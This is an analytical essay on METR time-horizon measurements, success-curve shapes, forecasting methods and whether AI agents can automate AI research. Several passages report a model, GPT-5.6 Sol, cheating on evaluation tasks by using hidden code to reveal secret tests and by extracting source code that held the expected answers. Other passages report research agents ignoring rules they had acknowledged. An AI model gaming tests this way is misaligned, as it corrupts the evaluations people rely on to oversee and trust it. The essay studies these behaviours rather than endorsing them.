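When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, an 80% horizon can mean two things. Moss, whose reanalysis gave each task its own difficulty, distinguishes a typical horizon from a marginal one. The typical 80% horizon is the length at which the agent completes a task of average difficulty 80% of the time. The marginal 80% horizon is the length at which it completes 80% of randomly chosen tasks.

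Suppose that an agent has a 12-hour 50% horizon on tasks of average difficulty, with a slope of 1.6. A third of tasks are average for their length, a third are as hard as average tasks five times as long, and a third are as easy as average tasks one fifth as long. The agent completes 80% of the average five-hour tasks, 98% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so it completes 67% of five-hour tasks overall. Its 80% horizon is therefore five hours on average tasks but only 2.5 hours on randomly chosen ones. Its 50% horizon is 12 hours on both, because at that length the gain on easy tasks exactly offsets the loss on hard ones.

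Moss estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. With differences this large, the two 80% horizons differ by roughly a factor of ten or more. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's published 15 minutes.

Moss described METR's figure as typical. METR staff replied that it is closer to marginal, because METR fits the logistic curve to every run on every task of a given length, easy or hard. Moss withdrew the description but doubted that the figure fully matches either definition.

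The marginal horizon is the relevant one for someone who must hand over a task without knowing how hard it is, but Moss's estimate of it is probably too low. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and found marginal 80% horizons for recent models about twice as long as METR's. He suggests that Moss's estimate is lower because Moss measured the spread in difficulty on all tasks, including those with only an estimated human time. Errors in those estimates look like differences in difficulty, which makes hard tasks seem more common than they are. Analysts using nearly the same data have moved the 80% horizon in opposite directions, by much more than Barry did by changing the curve.

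### Where extra length adds little difficulty

All these curves assume that difficulty changes smoothly with human time, but the tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian allowed for this by replacing the straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which they fitted to all 26 AI models at once.

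They compared their two versions with Barry's shared-slope logistic on 12 measures of how well each predicts unseen families of tasks. Both versions did better on all 12, and most of the improvement came from the models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes that METR's curve fits poorly. Some of the revised horizons for these models fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. The flat stretch explains little of the uncertainty about Opus 4.6, since the fits hardly differ for the strongest models.

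The flat stretch does affect how to read METR's chart of growth, because a small gain in ability moves the horizon across the whole stretch. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it to a task length. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's revised horizons were. METR's chart may therefore record growing ability well even where its values in minutes are wrong.

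Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond 30 hours. If 30-hour and 300-hour tasks were almost equally hard, a slightly better agent could have a horizon ten times as long. If difficulty rose steeply instead, the horizon could stall even as ability kept improving.

### Why the longest tasks cannot settle the shape

Success rates on very long tasks would be the best evidence for choosing between gradual curves. But the Time Horizon 1.1 suite has only five tasks longer than 16 hours, and few of those longer than eight hours have human timings.

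An agent with a 12-hour horizon would complete 25% of 24-hour tasks under the exponential curve and 36% under the log-logistic one. A researcher would need about 120 such tasks for an 80% chance of telling these rates apart at the 5% significance level. At 48 hours the rates are 6% and 25%, and about 20 tasks would be enough. Both calculations assume that the researcher already knows the horizon exactly and that tasks of the same length vary independently, so a real study would need more tasks. Running the agent again on the same tasks helps much less than adding new ones, because repeated runs usually give the same result.

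Even with 48-hour tasks, it would take more than 600 tasks to distinguish the log-logistic curve from the Weibull curve with κ = 0.6, which gives a 20% success rate at that length. At 120 hours, the log-logistic curve gives 14%, the Weibull curve gives 6%, and the exponential gives 0.1%.

Because there are so few long tasks, how METR scores a handful of runs can also determine the result, as its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case the model used code hidden in its intermediate submissions to reveal the task's secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

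| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Runs left out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Counted as success | over 270 h | – |

Leaving out the runs removed all data on several of the long tasks that provide the most information about the curve, which is why the upper end of the interval reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour estimate is nine times the length of the longest task, so it depends almost entirely on the assumed curve. METR relied instead on benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, which led it to believe that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

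The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November should reduce the problem. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about one work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If one work week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 99% horizon would still be between two minutes and 17 hours, depending on which of the four curves is used.

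### How many doublings to reach 99%

Forecasts often extend METR's trend to the date when the 50% horizon reaches some length, such as a month of work. An agent that completes half of month-long tasks may still be far from reliable on them.

Ord calculated how far horizons at higher success rates lag behind the 50% horizon on an exponential curve. The same calculation works for any curve that keeps its shape while the horizon grows. The table gives each delay as a number of doublings and as time, at four months per doubling instead of Ord's seven:

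| Curve | Doublings from 50% to 80% | Time | Doublings from 50% to 99% | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.6 | 7 months | 6.1 | 2 years |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 2.7 | 11 months | 10.2 | 3 years 5 months |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 2.5 | 10 months | 8.3 | 2 years 9 months |
| Weibull, κ = 5 | 0.3 | 6 weeks | 1.2 | 5 months |

These delays apply at any task length. An agent would go from failing half of all month-long tasks to almost never failing within half a year under a sharp threshold, but would take two to three and a half years under the gradual curves. Using the reported doubling time of 3.6 months shortens every delay by only a tenth, so the shape of the curve affects the delays more than the choice between recent estimates of the doubling time.

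However, the doubling time may not stay constant. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi reports that METR, in a study of Anthropic, estimated that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the doubling time fell to two months, all the delays in the table would be half as long.

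The calculation can also run in reverse. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of agents on its own research tasks rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. How fast the horizon grew depends on the curve:

| Curve | Doubling time from two- to four-hour tasks | Doubling time from four- to eight-hour tasks |
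|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 7.6 months | 7.3 months |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 4.6 months | 4.4 months |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 3.7 months | 3.0 months |
| Weibull, κ = 5 | 38 months | 37 months |

A sharp threshold would imply that progress had almost stopped, while the log-logistic curve implies growth at least as fast as on METR's tasks. The exponential curve fits these results badly, and a threshold fits much worse. Under the exponential curve, an agent that succeeds on 46% of tasks should succeed on 21% of tasks twice as long, but the actual rate was 35%.

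The curve for OpenAI's tasks may also have changed shape. Doubling the task length halved the odds of success in March but divided them by only 1.6 in October. If each range of task lengths is treated as a single length, a logistic curve through each month's two success rates gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon that rises only from 13 to 16 minutes. These are rough extrapolations, because each curve has only two points and no task was shorter than two hours, but they show that a 50% horizon can grow quickly while the 80% horizon barely changes.

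In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam similarly found that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. A flattening curve could explain part of this gap, and so could changes in the work that researchers give to agents. Success rates differ greatly by type of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run its models.

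### Three paths for future growth

The exponential trend in 50% horizons does not come from METR's choice of curve. METR staff have pointed out that many different success curves produce the same trend, and METR's method estimates the horizons without using release dates. But several mechanisms could produce an exponential trend up to now and then diverge.

Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate and a 12-hour horizon today. If developers keep halving its error rate every four months, its horizon will double every four months.

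Another possibility is that the error rate falls in the same way, but some obstacles remain that no model of this kind can overcome. If these obstacles alone would limit the horizon to 480 hours, the horizon follows a logistic curve over time, and its growth slows as it approaches that limit.

A third path depends on recovery from errors. For the agent described earlier, which makes one original error per hour and notices every error, a 12-hour horizon corresponds to R = 1.03, where R is the average number of new errors per repair. If R falls by 0.01 per month, the agent crosses the threshold at R = 1 in three months, and its horizon becomes unlimited.

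| Date | Falling error rate | Falling error rate with a fixed limit | Better recovery only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years ago | 1.4 min | 1.4 min | 1 h 23 min |
| One year ago | 1 h 30 min | 1 h 32 min | 2 h 47 min |
| Today | 12 h | 12 h | 12 h |
| In one year | 96 h | 82 h | unlimited |
| In two years | 768 h | 298 h | unlimited |

Past data are evidence against recovery being the only cause of growth in the horizon. If it were, the horizon three years ago would have been well over an hour, but METR's estimate for GPT-4, which came out nearly three years before Opus 4.6, is 3.5 minutes. METR also compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic trends for models released between 2019 and March 2025. The hyperbolic trend, which reaches infinity at a fixed date much like the recovery path, fitted far worse than the exponential.

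Falling error rates may have produced the growth in the horizon so far, and a recovery threshold could still lie ahead, with R dropping below 1 only in a future model. The horizon would then rise less dramatically than in the table, because an agent that misses some of its errors always has a finite horizon.

The horizon trend gives almost no evidence about whether there is a fixed limit. The two paths with falling error rates were only two minutes apart a year ago, far less than the uncertainty in any horizon, but they differ by a factor of 2.6 two years from now. METR rejects a logistic trend because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and it notes that small differences in the early data would lead to very different limits. That is a good reason not to forecast a particular limit, but it is not evidence that no limit exists.

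Moss reached a similar conclusion by fitting four trends to the models in the Time Horizon 1.1 data: exponential growth, two kinds of faster growth, and growth that levels off. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR staff objected that the alternatives would probably fit worse if models going back to 2019 were included. When Moss added METR's older data, the trends still fitted about equally well, although all the smooth ones fitted poorly around a visible bend where growth sped up.

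Researchers could detect a fixed limit earlier from individual tasks than from the trend. In the example with a 480-hour limit, the insurmountable obstacles cause about one failure in 40 today and one in six a year from now. Researchers could look for tasks that each new model fails at the same point, even with more attempts and a larger budget, while other failures become rarer from one model to the next.

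## What time horizons show about automating research

Forecasts of longer time horizons often lead to a claim about AI research. If agents could do the work of AI researchers, they could speed up the development of their own successors. The argument usually goes like this:

1. Agents' time horizons will soon be as long as a research project.
2. METR's tasks resemble research.
3. The success rate at the horizon is high enough to be useful.
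4. Agents will therefore be able to automate research projects.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines research as automatable when AI can autonomously make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Companies might still employ researchers after that point because of regulation or slow adoption. A time horizon doesn't measure the cost of the agent's work or of checking it.

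The claim about length is the easiest to defend. METR counts a working month as 167 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, has a horizon of 12 hours. If horizons keep doubling every four months from there, they will reach a month around May 2027. METR's original trend, with a doubling every six to seven months, pointed to 2030.

The meaning of a month-long horizon is less clear. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa points out that METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long human projects require collaboration. An agent with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works entirely alone. METR has no tasks in which the agent exchanges several messages with a person, so its data cannot distinguish these two cases.

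### What the mechanisms imply for a long project

Suppose a research project takes a person 400 hours, and an agent has a constant hazard rate and a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The agent would almost never complete the whole project in one attempt, but with perfect checks every 10 hours it would finish after about 480 hours of work, including retries.

If the agent cannot do 2% of the 10-hour pieces, it can complete at most 45% of such projects. If the checker also misses one bad piece in ten, 21% of the projects are correct, and the rest are flawed but look finished.

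Whether success on METR's tasks carries over to research also depends on why agents fail. If errors are independent and equally common in both kinds of work, task length is a reasonable guide to whether an agent will succeed. If agents fail because some steps are too difficult for them, an agent that reliably completes week-long programming tasks can still fail at a decision that takes a researcher ten minutes. Dividing a research project into shorter tasks may require such decisions, because the result of one experiment often determines which experiment is worth doing next.

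A 50% success rate is similarly ambiguous. It might mean that a second attempt rescues half of the failed projects, or that half of all projects fail every time. Even when some attempts succeed, somebody has to recognise them. How hard this is depends on the work:

| Work | How people find errors | Is one success among many attempts enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimising code against a score | They run an automatic scorer | Yes, if the score measures the real goal |
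| Running a specified experiment | Crashes are obvious, but subtle bugs require a review or a second run | Only if someone can identify the correct run |
| Choosing a question and judging the result | Experts study the work, sometimes for days | Rarely, because identifying the success is a large part of the work |

### Optimising code against a score

METR's RE-Bench, released in 2024, gave agents and human experts seven machine-learning engineering problems with automatic scoring. Both had the same total time per problem and could split it among several attempts, with only the best one counting. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high.

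The agents of 2024 were therefore quick to find improvements but gained less from additional time. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent reports by AI companies show newer models generally outperforming even humans who had between 8 and 40 hours for an optimisation problem. The same reports show low pass rates on complex debugging problems.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists other optimisation tasks on which agents have beaten experts, such as speeding up the training of a small GPT-2-class language model and using weaker models to train stronger ones.

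An agent can be useful on such work even if it rarely succeeds. If one attempt in 20 improves on the best known solution, 60 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one improvement. The scorer identifies it automatically, and the failed attempts cost only money. A 50% horizon would therefore understate what the agent can achieve. Cost is a better measure here. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", based on the point at which agents become more expensive than humans.

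Making many attempts and keeping the best can also exaggerate progress. If 100 solutions are equally good but their scores contain random errors, the best score will be about 2.5 standard deviations too high on average. In its AutoResearchExam benchmark, Bespoke Labs therefore lets agents work on 29 research tasks for 24 hours using one set of scores, then grades them on hidden tests. Hidden tests reveal improvements that do not generalise, though agents can sometimes exploit the scorer, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it extracted METR's secret tests.

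Some optimisation also has a limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a low-level program that uses a chip at 50% efficiency, which can become at most twice as fast. Similarly, if an AI system has two necessary processes that each use half of the computing power, making one of them ten times as efficient improves overall efficiency by a factor of only 1.8. Even if that process needed no computing power, overall efficiency would only double. Further progress then depends on the other process, which may be much harder to score.

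### Running a specified experiment

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

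OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of computation per day at OpenAI's public prices, and agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that its available computing power had also grown, so agents don't account for all of the increase.

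Success rates are more informative, but they include tasks completed with human help. In the previous six months, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If the success rate were 40%, for example, agents would complete fewer than 20% of such tasks without help. METR counts only unaided successes, so a horizon based on OpenAI's success rates isn't directly comparable with METR's.

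Researchers may sometimes have intervened when an agent would have recovered anyway. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If mistakes are harder to recognise in those tasks, the exclusion makes agents look more reliable than they are.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam argues that AI progress is not about to accelerate out of control. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam takes OpenAI's data to show that AI can still automate only short chunks of the research process. He also finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks has grown far more slowly than METR's chart would suggest, which supports this reading.

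An intern with a short 80% horizon can still save a researcher time if mistakes are easy to spot. A crashed training run is easy to notice, but a run that accidentally trains on its test data may produce an excellent result, and someone has to inspect the data to find the mistake. Repeating the experiment with the same faulty code would just reproduce the mistake.

Automatic tests miss many defects in ordinary software as well. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study of code changes that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. Project maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. At that rate, an agent whose changes passed the tests 80% of the time would produce an acceptable change only about 40% of the time.

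The cost of finding such defects can matter more than the cost of the agent. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* treats checking as the main constraint on long tasks if agents' hazard rates decline with task length. A declining hazard gives agents a better chance of completing very long tasks than a constant hazard would, but someone still has to check which results are right.

### Choosing a question and judging the result

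Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents can do research without a score to optimise. They obtained the central research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when data in tables has changed too much for a model to handle reliably. The agents could search the web, but the papers' findings were not online.

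For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own computation, and access to graphics processors for experiments. It could start other agents to help, request reviews from several AI tools, and check its remaining time and money. Each paper's original authors then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for a conference.

The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Human helpers fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The original authors found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

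Even so, the reviewers rejected both papers. They gave the paper on personas a 2 and the paper on changes in data a 1, on a scale from 1 to 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and dense writing. Neither paper made substantial progress on its question.

The most serious mistakes came early. The agent working on personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small experiments. It still had 110 hours left before its original deadline. It then wrote a paper claiming that no such detector could exist. One reviewer compared this to proving a general claim by example.

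The agents also had warnings from their own AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision and identified many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have begun again with fresh copies that didn't have the earlier work in their context, but rarely did. Both agents finished with more than half of their computation budget unused.

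These failures look more like a limit of judgement than a steady accumulation of engineering errors. Self-conditioning may also have played a part, since an early commitment stayed in the context and could have influenced everything that followed. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to call the problem a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to let go of an idea. Running many fresh agents on the same question would help to identify the cause, because a difficulty limit would make most of them fail in the same way.

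Other failures look more like deterioration over time. The agents acknowledged rules about exploration and paper length at the start, then ignored them later. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this partly to information lost when the software condensed the agents' context. More reasoning helped somewhat, since pilot runs with reasoning turned off had the same underlying problems but produced much worse writing and literature reviews.

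To check whether the agent software was the problem, the researchers repeated the question about changes in data with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex software. This agent found a real-world dataset, whereas the earlier ones had relied mostly on artificial examples. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left when it began to test a candidate properly. Its paper made no novel contribution either.

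Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate, since an agent that succeeded on half of all such projects would fail at both a quarter of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach. The core research team is openly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The detailed account of how the agents failed is stronger evidence than the two rejections, especially since AI reviewers raised many of the same objections.

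The study also did not include Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic had deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's ability to do advanced AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues could not test it fairly. The results are a useful warning about models from mid-2026, but they cannot show that later models have the same limit.

### Why one accepted paper is weak evidence

Researchers have also tested AI-written papers by submitting them for blind peer review. Sakana submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist to a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Intology reported that a paper by another system was accepted at the main ACL conference after humans helped prepare the manuscript.

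Conference reviewers are unreliable judges of a single paper. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS gave the same submissions to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a repeat of the process. If reviewers accept 5% of worthless papers, a company that submits 20 of them has a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted.

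This is the same problem as choosing the best of many noisy scores, except that a more reliable check takes much more effort. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the original authors had spent months on their questions and still needed days for a careful review. If every AI-written paper required this much attention, writing papers faster would mainly create more work for reviewers.

An accurate AI reviewer would remove much of this burden. The reviewers in the study correctly rejected every draft. Models may therefore be better at judging research than at producing it, but all the drafts were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A test would need to include good papers as well as bad ones to tell the difference.

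Models are also getting better at some research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in which Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Individual decisions are an important part of research, but the comparison does not test whether an agent will abandon a failing approach after days of work.

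### Do horizons understate or overstate research ability?

Time horizons can understate how much agents contribute because METR requires an agent to finish a task without help. A researcher can correct an agent halfway through or use only the good parts of its work. A company can also run many agents at once, and if it can easily recognise good results, even unreliable agents may contribute a lot to its research.

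Dwarkesh Patel, as quoted by Noahpinion, makes a broader case for optimism. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models have quickly become good at, because persistence and very wide knowledge can uncover many results that people have missed. The comparison is strongest where experiments have clear results. Experiments can be harder to check than proofs, which a mathematician can verify step by step, because an experiment with correct code can still be a poor test of its hypothesis.

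Time horizons may overstate models' ability to do research, partly because of the tasks METR selects. Kwa points out that AI companies can train models on almost anything a computer can grade, so METR would overestimate performance on real work unless it created more realistic gradable tasks than the companies do. METR's tasks are also more clearly defined than much research and require less knowledge of an existing project. Top engineers at AI companies would probably finish the tasks faster than METR's human testers did, and using their times would make the horizons shorter.

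AI agents may be much worse at some skills that research requires than at programming, as METR's results on visual computer use suggest. If an agent has a 12-hour horizon for software and a horizon 50 times shorter for another skill, it will fail half of the 14-minute tasks that require that skill. As METR notes, the date when AI automates research will depend on the last skills it acquires.

Longer horizons may also save less human work than they seem to. Kwa explains that an agent may need half as many interventions after its horizon doubles, but each may take longer because the remaining failures are more complex. If a researcher used to spend 15 minutes on each of four interventions and now spends 30 minutes on each of two, the total is still an hour. Calculating the speedup would require measuring all the time people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves.

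Time horizons probably understate what agents can do in parts of research where a computer can identify the best of many attempts. They are more likely to overstate ability when an agent has to decide what evidence would answer a question, because few of METR's tasks require that decision and the agent may not notice if it decides wrongly.

### What AI companies measure inside their own laboratories

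In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these estimates, and people still supervised the work. Despite the increase, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

These findings are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly. The true effect could be smaller if researchers have to check what Claude does, or larger if Claude also speeds up the parts it does not lead.

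Other internal measures give larger numbers. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In METR's *Notes*, Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain in a survey, but Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

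Productivity gains at individual tasks need not speed up the whole laboratory by the same factor, because researchers may still have to wait for experiments to run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its models. Even an agent that never made a mistake would still need computing power to run experiments.

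METR later studied Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, which is more direct evidence of acceleration. According to Noahpinion, METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, progress without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. But METR relied on private data and Anthropic's own capability index.

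Companies also give specific examples of models contributing to research. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that Luna's 81-page system card does not mention this. METR also judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

### How forecasters use horizons

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, uses time horizons to estimate when an "automated coder" will be able to take over an AI company's programming. Kokotajlo has lowered his estimate of the horizon this requires from three years of human work to one. No experiment can yet test either figure, because agents' horizons are still far shorter.

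The change matters less than the assumption about future growth. The table shows how long it would take to reach each horizon from 12 hours, if the next doubling takes four months:

| Time for each further doubling | One-year horizon | Three-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less than the one before | 22 months | 24 months |
| Always four months | 30 months | 36 months |
| 10% more than the one before | 41 months | 54 months |

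If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. Kwa thinks there is a good argument for some acceleration like this, because an AI that could do everything people can would have no finite horizon. But there is little data on how strong the acceleration will be. According to Kwa, changing this one assumption in the AI Futures model can move the date of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

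The required success rate also matters. If an automated coder needs a one-year horizon at 80% success rather than 50%, the gradual curves considered earlier would add 1.6 to 2.7 doublings. That is at least as many as raising the requirement from one year to three years would add. Kwa also built a simpler, eight-parameter model that predicts AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

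Automating programming would not necessarily make progress accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether an improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce another improvement of at least the same size. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

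return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the resources devoted to research have both roughly tripled each year. They put the effect of efficiency on capability at 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index. The condition therefore holds if one additional point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

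To compare this threshold with recent progress, they spread the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives about 9% per point. On these figures, each point of progress eventually leads to about 0.56 further points through faster research, those lead to 0.32 more, and so on. The total is about 2.3 points, including the original point, so the feedback more than doubles an initial improvement but does not sustain itself. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a roughly twelvefold productivity gain.

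Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he measures its strength in the same way, each point currently leads to only 0.1 to 0.2 further points. Cunningham and colleagues calculated much stronger feedback, but they used a productivity gain that they consider too high.

Their threshold is also uncertain. The effect of capability on research effort has probably increased as models have improved, so an average over 16 points could hide a stronger effect today. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing that went to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. But better algorithms may work only with larger training runs, and companies may run short of computing power or money. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) wrote that they could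 not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Such an acceleration could also be narrow. Agents might become much better at optimising algorithms, and so speed up further optimisation, without becoming equally good at choosing research questions or doing other work. Their horizons on scorable software tasks could then grow very quickly while their ability to run a whole research project improved much more slowly.
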